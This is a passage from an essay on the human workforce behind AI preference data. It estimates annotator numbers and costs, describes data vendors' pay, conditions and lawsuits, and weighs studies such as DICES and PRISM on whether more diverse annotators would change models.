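Meta bought far more comparisons than OpenAI had, partly because it needed fewer written answers. It stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 because the model's own were often as good as the annotators'. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Meta attributes the growth to new annotators joining and to annotators getting faster with practice. The appendix gives no headcount, but assuming five minutes per comparison and a 40-hour week, the first batch would need about 12 people, the average batch 211 and the last 520. Spread over a year, all 14 batches would need only 59 full-time equivalents.

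Anthropic's project was smaller, and a small group did a larger share of the work. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from red teaming. They relied on about 30 regular workers, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A wider group did most of the red teaming. When the researchers first checked, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Among the regular workers, those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons, because they took on more tasks and were paid by the task instead of by the hour.

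Open platforms are the opposite extreme. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. By January 2024, the site had collected around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The French government runs a similar service to gather preferences in French, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the service had collected 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026.

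The last column of this table applies the basic formula, assuming 15 minutes for each InstructGPT ranking and five minutes for every other judgement. It leaves out training, review and discarded work.

| Project | Published volume | People | Full-time equivalents (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 51,094 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | about 40 | 6 |
| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | about 162,000 comparisons | about 30 regulars, plus others | 7 |
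| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 comparisons | not given | 59 |
| *HelpSteer* | 37,120 rated answers | about 200 | 2 |
| HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) | 40,476 pairs, 3 to 5 judgements each | over 6,400 | 5 to 8 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for nine months | fewer than 20 | 3 to 5 |
| *Chatbot Arena* | about 240,000 votes | over 90,000 | 10 |
| *compar:IA* | 250,000 votes | the public | 10 |

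Fewer than 20 people worked on Skywork's data and over 6,400 on HelpSteer3, yet the two projects used similar amounts of labour. A developer can get the same number of judgements from a small team working for many months or from thousands of people working an afternoon each, so a large number of comparisons doesn't by itself require a large workforce. HelpSteer3 may have used so many people because it covered 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages, and because more than half of its pairs came from annotators with a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency in a particular language.

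Reported volumes of feedback can be as confusing as headcounts. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' advice in social dilemmas with people's preferences. Its abstract gives 23,000 scenarios, but the body counts 2,262. Ten annotators chose an action for each scenario, making 22,620 choices, so the abstract seems to count judgements as scenarios. Three other annotators had checked each of the original 2,480 scenarios, which brings the total to about 30,000 human judgements. At two minutes each, these would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work for one person, even with 13 people per scenario.

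Some human feedback also comes from people whom headcounts leave out. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published practices, notes that Anthropic first trained its reward models on material from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes as preferences. Meta supplemented its own 1.4 million comparisons with about 1.5 million from public datasets, over a million of which came from Stack Exchange.

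### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Most developers buy comparisons through a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators. Lambert describes vendors as unable to meet demand. They favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and often discount the first batches to attract customers. After signing a contract, the developer and vendor agree on instructions, which are long documents with many corner cases and priorities. Vendors schedule annotators weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding, so a developer whose model isn't ready can't always postpone the work.

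The data then arrives in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches for calibration and expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

That doesn't always happen. A team doing this for the first time may not have its training and evaluation tools ready, and then it spends the last weeks collecting judgements on answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never goes into a final model. He also says data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

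His example of a small contract costs about $500,000. Each annotator can work at most about 240 hours in six weeks, so a job of 24,000 hours, or 12 full-time equivalents, needs 100 people to finish within one six-week contract.

### The price of a comparison

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that human preference data costs $1.30 to $1.55 per sample. The estimate is based on the cost of an earlier dataset of 39,000 to 45,000 samples and covers only the annotators' labour. If each judgement takes five minutes, that is about $16 to $19 an hour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a lower estimate, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At these prices, the labour for Llama 2's comparisons would cost between $140,000 and $2.2 million.

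A vendor would charge more than the cost of labour, possibly much more. Most of Sama's workers in Kenya took home little more than a tenth of the hourly price OpenAI paid. If labour cost $1.40 a comparison, Lambert's $500,000 would buy about 357,000 comparisons if the vendor charged nothing on top, or about 179,000 if half the money went on recruitment, management and profit.

Prices for experts are harder to find. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) paid crowdworkers £0.41 for each example that three of them labelled, or about 14p a label. It calls large-scale expert annotation costly and difficult to scale, but gives no price. The pronoun researchers made a partial comparison, between ordinary crowdworkers and carefully recruited local students. The students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, two thirds more than the crowdworkers' nominal price, but that price rose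 to $93.33 once the researchers had excluded unusable crowdworkers. Paying more for better annotators may therefore save money. Both studies concerned short language tasks, however, and an expert comparing two long answers in medicine or mathematics would cost far more.

How much more a specialist's comparison costs depends on time as well as pay. A generalist who earns $15 an hour and takes five minutes costs $1.25 per comparison. A specialist who earns $100 an hour and takes 20 minutes costs $33.33, almost 27 times as much. If specialists made 5% of 1.4 million comparisons at these illustrative rates, they would cost $2.3 million and the generalists $1.7 million. The specialists' work would amount to only about 12 full-time equivalents, so a large budget for human data may pay for rather few people.

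### Estimates for a frontier model

Nobody outside the leading laboratories has the numbers needed to apply the formula to their latest models. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown, so even $N$ is uncertain. Llama 2's weekly figures are unusually detailed, but they are from 2023, and later models may have used more or fewer human comparisons.

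Two sets of illustrative assumptions give a rough range. In the low case, a laboratory uses AI feedback wherever it can and buys 200,000 human comparisons, each made by one annotator in three minutes. Training, review and discarded work add 20%, for a total of 12,000 hours, or 6 full-time equivalents. In the high case, the laboratory buys 5 million comparisons, each made by three annotators who take ten minutes apiece. The extra work doubles the time to 5 million hours, or 2,500 full-time equivalents.

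The high estimate is more than 400 times the low one, and no published figure rules out either. The number of human comparisons accounts for a factor of 25, so disclosing it would narrow the range more than disclosing any other single figure. The headcount would still be uncertain, because it depends on how many hours each person works. To finish the high case in three months, the laboratory would need 10,000 people working full time, or about 77,000 working five hours a week.

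Both estimates cover only comparisons, not the writing of tasks for a model to attempt. A specialist can spend hours writing one difficult task, and 10,000 such tasks at five hours each would require another 25 full-time equivalents, more than four times the low estimate for comparisons.

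## Who the annotators are and how they are employed

Most laboratories get their annotators through vendors. Some vendors run offices with their own staff, as Sama did in Kenya. Others run a platform, a website where people register and take on tasks from home. Some platforms find recruits through another company.

Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of these workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge. Longreads summarises the feature, and 科技迷M (2026) presents it at length in Chinese in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. One worker, given the pseudonym Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT. She saw a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which linked to the vendor Mercor. After an AI system interviewed her, Mercor had her sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people on a project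 whose managers called the laboratory only "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training.

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026), a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, used press reports, union statements and company publications to identify who supplies AI data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It found at least 30 vendors, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The real numbers are probably higher, because the list includes only relationships that are public.

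The technology companies also resell this labour. Amazon offers users of its cloud service more than 500,000 contractors through Mechanical Turk, or outside vendors it has screened for security. Silva found no indication that the screening covers working conditions.

### Employees, agency workers and contractors

A worker's rights depend largely on their legal status. An *employee* works under the direction of an employer, who must provide whatever the law guarantees, such as a minimum wage and, in many countries, paid leave. An *agency worker* has a contract with one firm but works for another, which may direct the work day to day. An *independent contractor* sells a service, decides how and when to do it, and bears the risk of having no work. Minimum-wage and overtime laws generally don't cover contractors, so a vendor saves money by using them.

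*Misclassification* means treating someone as a contractor when the law would count them as an employee. The tests vary by country and state. To classify someone as a contractor in California, a company generally has to show that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business doing the same kind of work. If it can't show all three, the worker is an employee.

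Data platforms can argue the first point because annotators often choose their own hours, but monitoring software and compulsory training weaken that argument. The second point looks harder to argue for a company that sells training data, unless it can persuade a court that it only introduces freelancers to clients.

Workers have brought several such cases. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) describes a class action alleging that the vendor Surge AI deliberately misclassified its annotators and demanded "off-the-clock" training. The Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the workers, made similar allegations against Scale AI in 2024. Mercor faced three class actions within seven months over its use of contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs*. *AI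 Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports on another proposed class action, which reached a federal court in California in July 2026. The suit accuses a recruiter of AI trainers of misclassifying thousands of college students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. These are all allegations, and many class actions are settled without a ruling on the workers' status.

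A data breach in spring 2026 led to a separate group of suits against Mercor, at least seven by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They concern privacy, but some claims also bear on Mercor's control over its contractors: the plaintiffs say that the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and exposed screenshots in the breach. Mercor "strongly" disputes what it calls speculative claims. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

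For agency workers, the dispute is about which company is responsible. Google and Meta have both denied in court that they employ their vendors' workers. The German development agency GIZ (2026) argues that the companies that gain most from the work are not legally accountable for its conditions, and that this arrangement, rather than a few bad employers, causes the low pay and intensive monitoring.

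### From general labelling to specialist work

Scale AI grew by organising hundreds of thousands of people to label data for self-driving cars, online shops and chatbots, according to *Feeding the machine*. By early 2024 it needed programmers. The Verge's *Who's making the most money in AI* reports that Scale requested 1,200 programmers from Mercor, then an agency that matched overseas software engineers with technology companies. When the engineers complained of missing pay, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody decided to bypass Scale and supply workers to the AI laboratories himself.

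According to Dzieza's feature, the laboratories wanted specialists because models trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a program can test code but not a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down exactly what makes a piece of work good.

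In Katya's first job at Mercor, she and her colleagues wrote questions that a user might put to a chatbot, then an ideal answer and a detailed rubric for each. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. A laboratory can use a rubric to grade any number of answers to the same question, whereas a comparison covers only two. This helps explain why a laboratory might pay a professional for several hours of work to get one rubric.

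Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and consultants, among others, to break their jobs into steps, according to Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers*. Many people who do this kind of work don't do it as a career. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do it in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work.

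General work hasn't disappeared. A few days after Katya's first project ended, Mercor offered her another, in which she rated chatbots' conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone, much as InstructGPT's annotators did years before.

### The size of the vendors

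beSpacific quotes the headcounts that vendors gave Dzieza's readers to marvel at: about 30,000 professionals a week at Mercor and more than 700,000 graduates at Scale. The figures aren't comparable, since Mercor's is a weekly count and Scale's seems to be a registered total.

Revenue is a better guide to how much work the vendors sell, but most of the figures are estimates or come from the companies themselves. Mercor announced annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's revenue times twelve) of $500 million in September 2025, and investors valued it at $10 billion that year. Silva cites reports that Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's income, or around 20%, which implies a total of about $750 million. The figures for Surge are the least reliable here, because they come from market trackers quoted by aitrainer.work, a jobs site. Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates,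 entered the market more recently. Its figures come from AI for Social Impact's newsletter, *Deep Dive*.

| Vendor | People | Annual or annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | over 700,000 contributors | about $750 million (implied, before mid-2025) |
| Mercor | about 30,000 a week | $500 million (September 2025) |
| Surge AI | about 50,000 contractors | over $1.4 billion (early 2026, estimated) |
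| Handshake | 18 million registered users, not all of them annotators | nearly $1 billion (2026) |

Mercor's figures suggest that most of its workers are part-time. Revenue of $500 million a year is about $320 a week for each of 30,000 people. Even if Mercor kept nothing for itself, that would pay for only about seven hours at $45 an hour. (The headcount is more recent than the revenue, which has probably grown, so the true number of hours may be higher.)

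Hourly rates vary widely within one vendor. AI Productivity, a website that isn't a strong source for such details, gives $150 for a poet and $45 for a social media marketer, apparently per hour. It also reports that in late 2025 Mercor abruptly ended Musen, a Meta project that paid about 5,000 workers $21 an hour, and offered $16 an hour on its replacement. Mercor said the new project had steadier work and a higher limit on hours. An annotator who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on the new project to earn the same amount.

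### Pay and conditions

The most detailed figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

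Hourly pay overstates what these workers earn for their time. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Counting both working and waiting time, someone with the median pay and hours would earn $13.59 an hour with three unpaid hours of waiting a week, and $11.76 with eight.

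A union and a campaign group have a stake in these findings, and workers with grievances may have been more willing to answer. The percentages are also rough, because only 160 people responded. But the survey covers far more people than most press reports quote, and its questions about hours and pay are less open to interpretation than questions about feelings would be.

Conditions elsewhere are often worse. In another report, GIZ (2026) describes informal employment and limited social protection across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed platform workers around the world. According to Silva, it found that workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions, even when they did the same tasks for the same client at least as well as workers in richer countries. Fairwork has also scored four of the 30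 vendors on Silva's list, and none reached 5 out of 10. Only two of the four guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage.

Scale told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas". It said its contributors choose when and how much they work, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Workers in the Philippines who labelled data through Scale for Google's self-driving cars told Equal Times in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum. Appen, another vendor, said it had since introduced rates that meet local minimum wages. Amazon referred to its supplier standards, which require safe conditions and respectful treatment.

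Some annotators like the work. Katya enjoyed working with the models, found the pay good and said it felt like having a real job. The workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity studied valued the work's flexibility and accessibility. Dzieza writes that people can make decent money if they are fast, lucky and suitably qualified, and satisfy each platform's productivity measures. Many people don't meet those conditions, and even those who do can't count on having work the next week.

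Much of that insecurity comes from the vendors' reliance on large clients. Silva found that one client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client can usually choose among several vendors. In 2023, US workers who trained Google's model through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google, which provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, ended the contract. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. Other workers could still conclude that winning a raise may lead a client to end the contract.

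In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale, and Google and other customers left, reportedly to keep their plans from Meta. A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale said there was no evidence that the investment had affected contributors' earnings or opportunities.

Workers have also tried to organise. According to press reports that Silva cites, people at GlobalLogic who were improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs in September 2025 after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes AI training, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better wages. Labellers in Kenya have formed their own association, which Rojas (2025), in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, describes as part of a movement that extends to Colombia.

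### Whether bad conditions produce bad data

Paying annotators a fixed amount per comparison is likely to reward careless work unless reviewers catch it. For example, if a vendor pays $1.50 for a comparison and expects it to take six minutes, the expected wage is $15 an hour. An annotator who checks the facts and takes nine minutes earns $10 an hour, while one who skims and takes three minutes earns $30.

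Annotators report this kind of pressure. More than half of the surveyed US workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that such conditions make AI systems riskier. They may well be right, but their survey measured workers' opinions about accuracy, not accuracy itself. To measure the effect, a developer could give similar groups of annotators the same pairs of answers with different time limits, then count how often each group agreed with careful experts.

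Other researchers measured data quality but didn't isolate what affected it. In the pronoun study, the researchers recruited and paid the local students differently from the crowdworkers, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Markov and colleagues linked vague instructions to inconsistent labels, which is slightly more direct evidence, but they observed this in the course of their work and didn't test it experimentally.

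Sudden project closures are well documented, but their effect on the data is not. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor next wrote to her on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her last judgements that night were probably worse than her first. Closures probably also waste the experience annotators have gained on a project.

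An annotator in a hurry can also paste in a chatbot's answer instead of writing one. The developer then pays for human work but receives a chatbot's output, and the new model may learn the chatbot's mistakes. Surveys are a poor measure of how common this is, because an annotator who admits to it could lose the job. Monitoring software might catch some of it, but would subject annotators to the close control that plaintiffs in the misclassification suits complain about.

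### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they publish about their main models. Three of the indicators cover whether a company discloses the five largest sources of its human-made data, the instructions it gave the workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections.

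These three criteria belong to a group of twelve on how companies acquire data, of which companies met 31% on average. IBM met all twelve. AI21 Labs met eleven, which must include at least two of the three on human work. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney met none. OpenAI met one, Anthropic three, and Google and Meta four each, but those totals don't show how many, if any, of the criteria they met concerned annotators.

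In the 2024 edition, several companies added to what was known about data labour by stating that they used none, so a point doesn't always mean that a company has described its workforce. A zero is also imperfect evidence of secrecy, because xAI, Mistral and Midjourney submitted no reports and Wan and colleagues may have missed something when they searched public documents instead. Each company did have a chance to correct its score. Nvidia declined to take part, but its HelpSteer papers give the number of annotators and describe how they worked.

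The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Silva adds that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

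The indicator on workers covers their pay, where they live and how the law protects them, but its definition doesn't mention how many there are, so even full marks would not require disclosing that number.

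## The argument for diverse annotators

People who ask for "diverse" annotators may mean any of three things. A cohort can cover a wide range of people, with at least one from every relevant group. It can match the proportions of groups in a population, such as the model's users. Or it can cover a range of expertise, so that a nurse, a lawyer and a programmer each judge answers they know something about. Coyne reserves "diverse" for the first kind of cohort and calls the second "representative".

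Suppose a developer wants 100 annotators to judge jokes about religion for a model that people use worldwide. For variety, it could recruit five people from each of 20 groups, including one of people with no religion. Someone on the panel would then probably notice if a joke mocked a rite that few outsiders have heard of. But the panel's average verdict would be a poor estimate of what users think, because a tiny sect would have as many votes as the Catholic Church.

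A panel that mirrors the users would give a better estimate, but it would probably leave out the sect. If one user in 500 belongs to it, a random panel of 100 people has an 18% chance of including a member. The developer would need about 1,500 people for a 95% chance. A panel of experts, who might be scholars of religion, comedians, and lawyers who know which countries punish blasphemy, could explain why a joke offends, but not how many people it would offend.

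Recruiting annotators who mirror a model's users still requires deciding which users to count. A sample of current users leaves out anyone who stopped using the model because its jokes were offensive.

### What the annotators are for

The right panel of annotators depends on why the developer wants other people's judgements, and Coyne separates three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. In *evidence*, they tell the designers facts they don't know or what some community thinks. In *authority*, their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent, and Coyne compares them to a small legislature.

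Extension needs little annotator diversity. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and they chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. Coyne considers it misplaced to complain that the annotators on such a project are unrepresentative, and would even expect them to resemble the designers. However, designers who want a model that respects community standards need annotators who know those standards.

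Diversity is useful when annotators supply evidence, but the kind of diversity needed depends on the question. The obvious way to learn what a community finds offensive is to sample its members in proportion to the community's makeup. A developer who wants to learn how an answer might hurt people needs a wide range of annotators, because people exposed to a harm often notice it when outsiders don't.

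In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, Barman, Lohse and de Regt develop this idea from the philosophy of science. They argue that people in different social positions know different things, and that a blind spot often becomes visible only by contrast with another point of view. For instance, primatologists explained social hierarchies mainly by the behaviour of males until more women entered the field and noticed the active part females played. On this view, no single annotator has to be balanced, because balance can come from several people with clear and opposing views.

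The analogy between primatologists and annotators is limited because primatologists read one another's work, argued and changed their theories, while annotators mostly work alone and the developer then merges their choices. The philosophical argument therefore supports having diverse annotators discuss answers more strongly than having them choose separately.

Annotators must be suitably chosen as a group to have authority over a developer. Taking a job comparing answers is not enough. Coyne argues that a group could gain some authority if it were a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agreed to accept its decisions. There may also be a case for giving small minorities more seats than their share of the population. If the developer removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff, the group loses the independence on which its authority rested. A developer that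 advertises a representative panel but keeps control would appear to hand over responsibility for the model without doing so.

One model can need all three roles. Coyne would mostly let the designers choose whether its humour is dry or boisterous, since that is a matter of style. Whether a particular joke offends Hindus is a question of evidence about Hindus. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about whether the model should joke about sacred figures at all, and a representative body has its best claim to decide questions of this kind. Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each kind of question, with its own annotators and instructions, and admits that this takes more computation.

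### The argument in four premises

The usual case for diversity runs as follows:

1. Judgements of the same answers differ systematically between groups of people.
2. Present cohorts do not resemble the model's users.
3. The model takes on the judgements of its cohort.
4. A more diverse cohort would therefore give a better or fairer model.

The last step requires a value judgement as well as facts. If the other premises hold, a different cohort of annotators would produce a different model, but whether that model is better depends on the purpose the annotators were meant to serve. Premises 1 and 2 concern only people, so researchers can test them without training a model.

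The size of any mismatch depends on both at once. Let $c_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the cohort, $u_g$ its share among users, and $m_g$ the proportion of the group that calls a given answer unsafe. Then the cohort's overall verdict differs from the users' by

$$\sum_g (c_g - u_g)\,m_g.$$

The gap is zero if all groups judge alike or if the cohort mirrors the users. Suppose, for illustration, that people over 55 are 25% of users but only 5% of the cohort, and that 40% of them call an answer unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. The cohort's figure is then 30.5% and the users' 32.5%. A badly skewed cohort and a real difference of opinion have produced a gap of two points. If the two groups stood at 80% and 20% instead, the gap would be 12 points. (All of this assumes that annotators judge like other members of their group. A 65-year-old who does online tasks for money may not be typical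 of users over 55.)

### DICES

Most annotation projects have three to five people judge each conversation, too few to compare groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had the same 123 people in the United States judge all 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Because everyone judged the same conversations, differences between groups cannot be due to their having seen different material.

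The team, most of them at Google, aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic categories. Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made their judgement "unsafe". The team then dropped 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 made 36,400 judgements, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

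Aroyo and colleagues compared how much the members of each ethnic group agreed with one another. White annotators agreed significantly more than others, and multiracial annotators significantly less, when agreement was measured by the share who chose their group's most popular answer. On a standard reliability statistic, Latino annotators agreed most. This is weaker support for premise 1 than it may seem, because two groups with the same level of internal agreement may have chosen the same answer or opposite ones. The team did conclude that some demographic traits influence safety judgements more than others. But the 104 annotators were spread over five ethnic categories and three generations, an average of seven per combination, which is very few for conclusions about, say, older Asian Americans.

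The clearest gap in DICES is between the annotators and the in-house safety experts. The expert verdict differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Expertise seems to have mattered a great deal, but the experts also write the rating guidelines, so some of the gap may reflect company policy that the annotators had no way of knowing.

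Removing annotators judged careless changed the makeup of the cohort. By Aroyo and colleagues' counts, it took out 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black annotators but none of the 22 Latino ones. All 19 may have been careless, but someone who sincerely found every conversation safe would have failed the same check, and the team acknowledges that it can't yet cleanly separate sincere disagreement from error.

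A larger companion set covers 990 conversations and 173 annotators in the United States and India, each of whom judged only some of them.

### PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let people choose what to discuss with language models. They recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online research platform. Two subsamples roughly matched the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then normally held six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale.

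The task took 70 minutes on average, so the project used about 1,750 hours of participants' time, less than one person would work full time in a year. At £9 an hour, their pay came to under £16,000. A broad cohort can be laborious to recruit, but it doesn't require a large amount of annotation.

Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings depended on who was judging. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation may be noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Rankings also depended on subject matter, with zephyr-7b doing well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversation, and claude-2 doing the reverse.

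People also raised different subjects, which makes the rankings harder to interpret. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region. Of the associations tested between identity and topic, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would give about 1%. To limit the problem, the team ranked the models on a subset of participants who had equal numbers of each kind of conversation. It also looked at people who had asked nearly the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists, and found that individuals still preferred different answers.

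In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested how well a sample of participants could choose a model for everyone. They found the sample's favourite model and measured how highly other people rated it. Small samples were more likely to pick a poor model. In the American data, samples of 100 men made worse choices for the population as a whole than samples of 100 people drawn from everyone. Samples of 100 white participants appeared to make better choices for the whole population than representative samples of the same size, while leaving non-white participants worse off. An improvement in the average can thus hide a loss to a minority. No choice satisfied most people, since even the most popular model came top only 45% of the time when shown beside up to three others.

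All the participants used English, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample still leans white, Western and educated. The experiment was also about choosing among finished models, so it can't measure how much the same people's feedback would have changed a model during training.

### Similar averages among 550 annotators

A 2026 study of social dilemmas provides evidence for the opposite view. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave 550 annotators everyday situations and had them choose between two actions, one of which showed more of a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. In one dilemma, a manager who feared layoffs had to decide whether to admit this fear to an equally frightened team. The researchers then calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that showed more of the trait.

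The rates were close. Women and men differed by at most two percentage points on any of the four traits. The widest gap between annotators from England and the United States was four points, on emotion regulation (50% and 46%). The widest gap between age groups was six points, with those aged 18 to 34 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41%.

These are averages over hundreds of scenarios, though, and they can hide opposite opinions. Suppose young people advise frankness at work and reserve with their families, while older people advise the opposite. Both groups could favour frankness in half the scenarios and still disagree about every one. Ruling this out would require comparing the groups on each scenario, which is hard with ten annotators per scenario. The cohort also lacked geographic variety, where PRISM found some of its largest shifts.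 Only about 7% of the judgements came from people outside England and the United States.

The study is decent evidence that age and gender don't make British and American annotators favour generally more empathetic or more assertive advice. It offers no evidence on jokes about religion, and very little on annotators in other countries.

### When groups differ

Subject matter probably explains part of the contrast. In PRISM's survey, participants broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings for whether it should reflect their own values averaged 54 and were spread over most of the scale. Demographic differences are likely to show up more on contested subjects such as abortion than on simple factual questions, and DICES and PRISM both sought out contentious material.

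Ordinary feedback contains less contentious material. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) classified 6,501 texts from Anthropic's public preference data by the main value each expressed. Seeking information for a practical purpose accounted for 37% and seeking knowledge for its own sake for 31%, while justice and human or animal rights made up 3%. If that sample is typical, using a narrow group of annotators may not matter for most of the data. But 3% of Anthropic's dataset is still about 5,000 comparisons, and requests for information can also be contentious, such as a request for a neutral history of a border dispute.

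How much annotators' preferences differ depends on the demographic trait as well as the topic. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. People aged 55 and over also declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are closely matched, so 2.8 places may not reflect a large difference in preferences. Even so, a developer that balanced its annotators by ethnicity alone would miss the larger effect of age.

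Annotators' politics can affect how they label political text. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowdworkers labelled social media posts about American elections, and Republicans applied the label "hate speech" more often than others did. But most associations between demographics and labels were small. The study had only 34 crowdworkers for about 3,000 labelling assignments, so a few people's labelling habits could account for an apparent group difference.

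Researchers still disagree about how much annotators' demographics explain the differences in their judgements. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reviews both sides. Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that judgements of offensiveness and politeness differed systematically by age, gender, race and education, but Deng and colleagues (2023) analysed eight datasets and found that such traits explained only a limited part of the variation.

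Both can be right. Suppose 40% of one group of 500 people and 30% of another group of 500 call a joke offensive. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Yet group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in individual verdicts, because most of the disagreement is within the groups. Premise 1 is true in this example, but a person's group is still a poor guide to what they find offensive.

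The evidence supports premise 1 to a moderate degree, for contentious subjects and some traits. It doesn't support the stronger claim that people from different groups generally judge chatbots' answers differently.

### Who the present annotators are

Premise 2 compares two populations that are both hard to define. The best-known figures on annotators come from a survey of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors. Only 19 answered, and most of those were young graduates. Even the full group was too small to represent the worldwide public.

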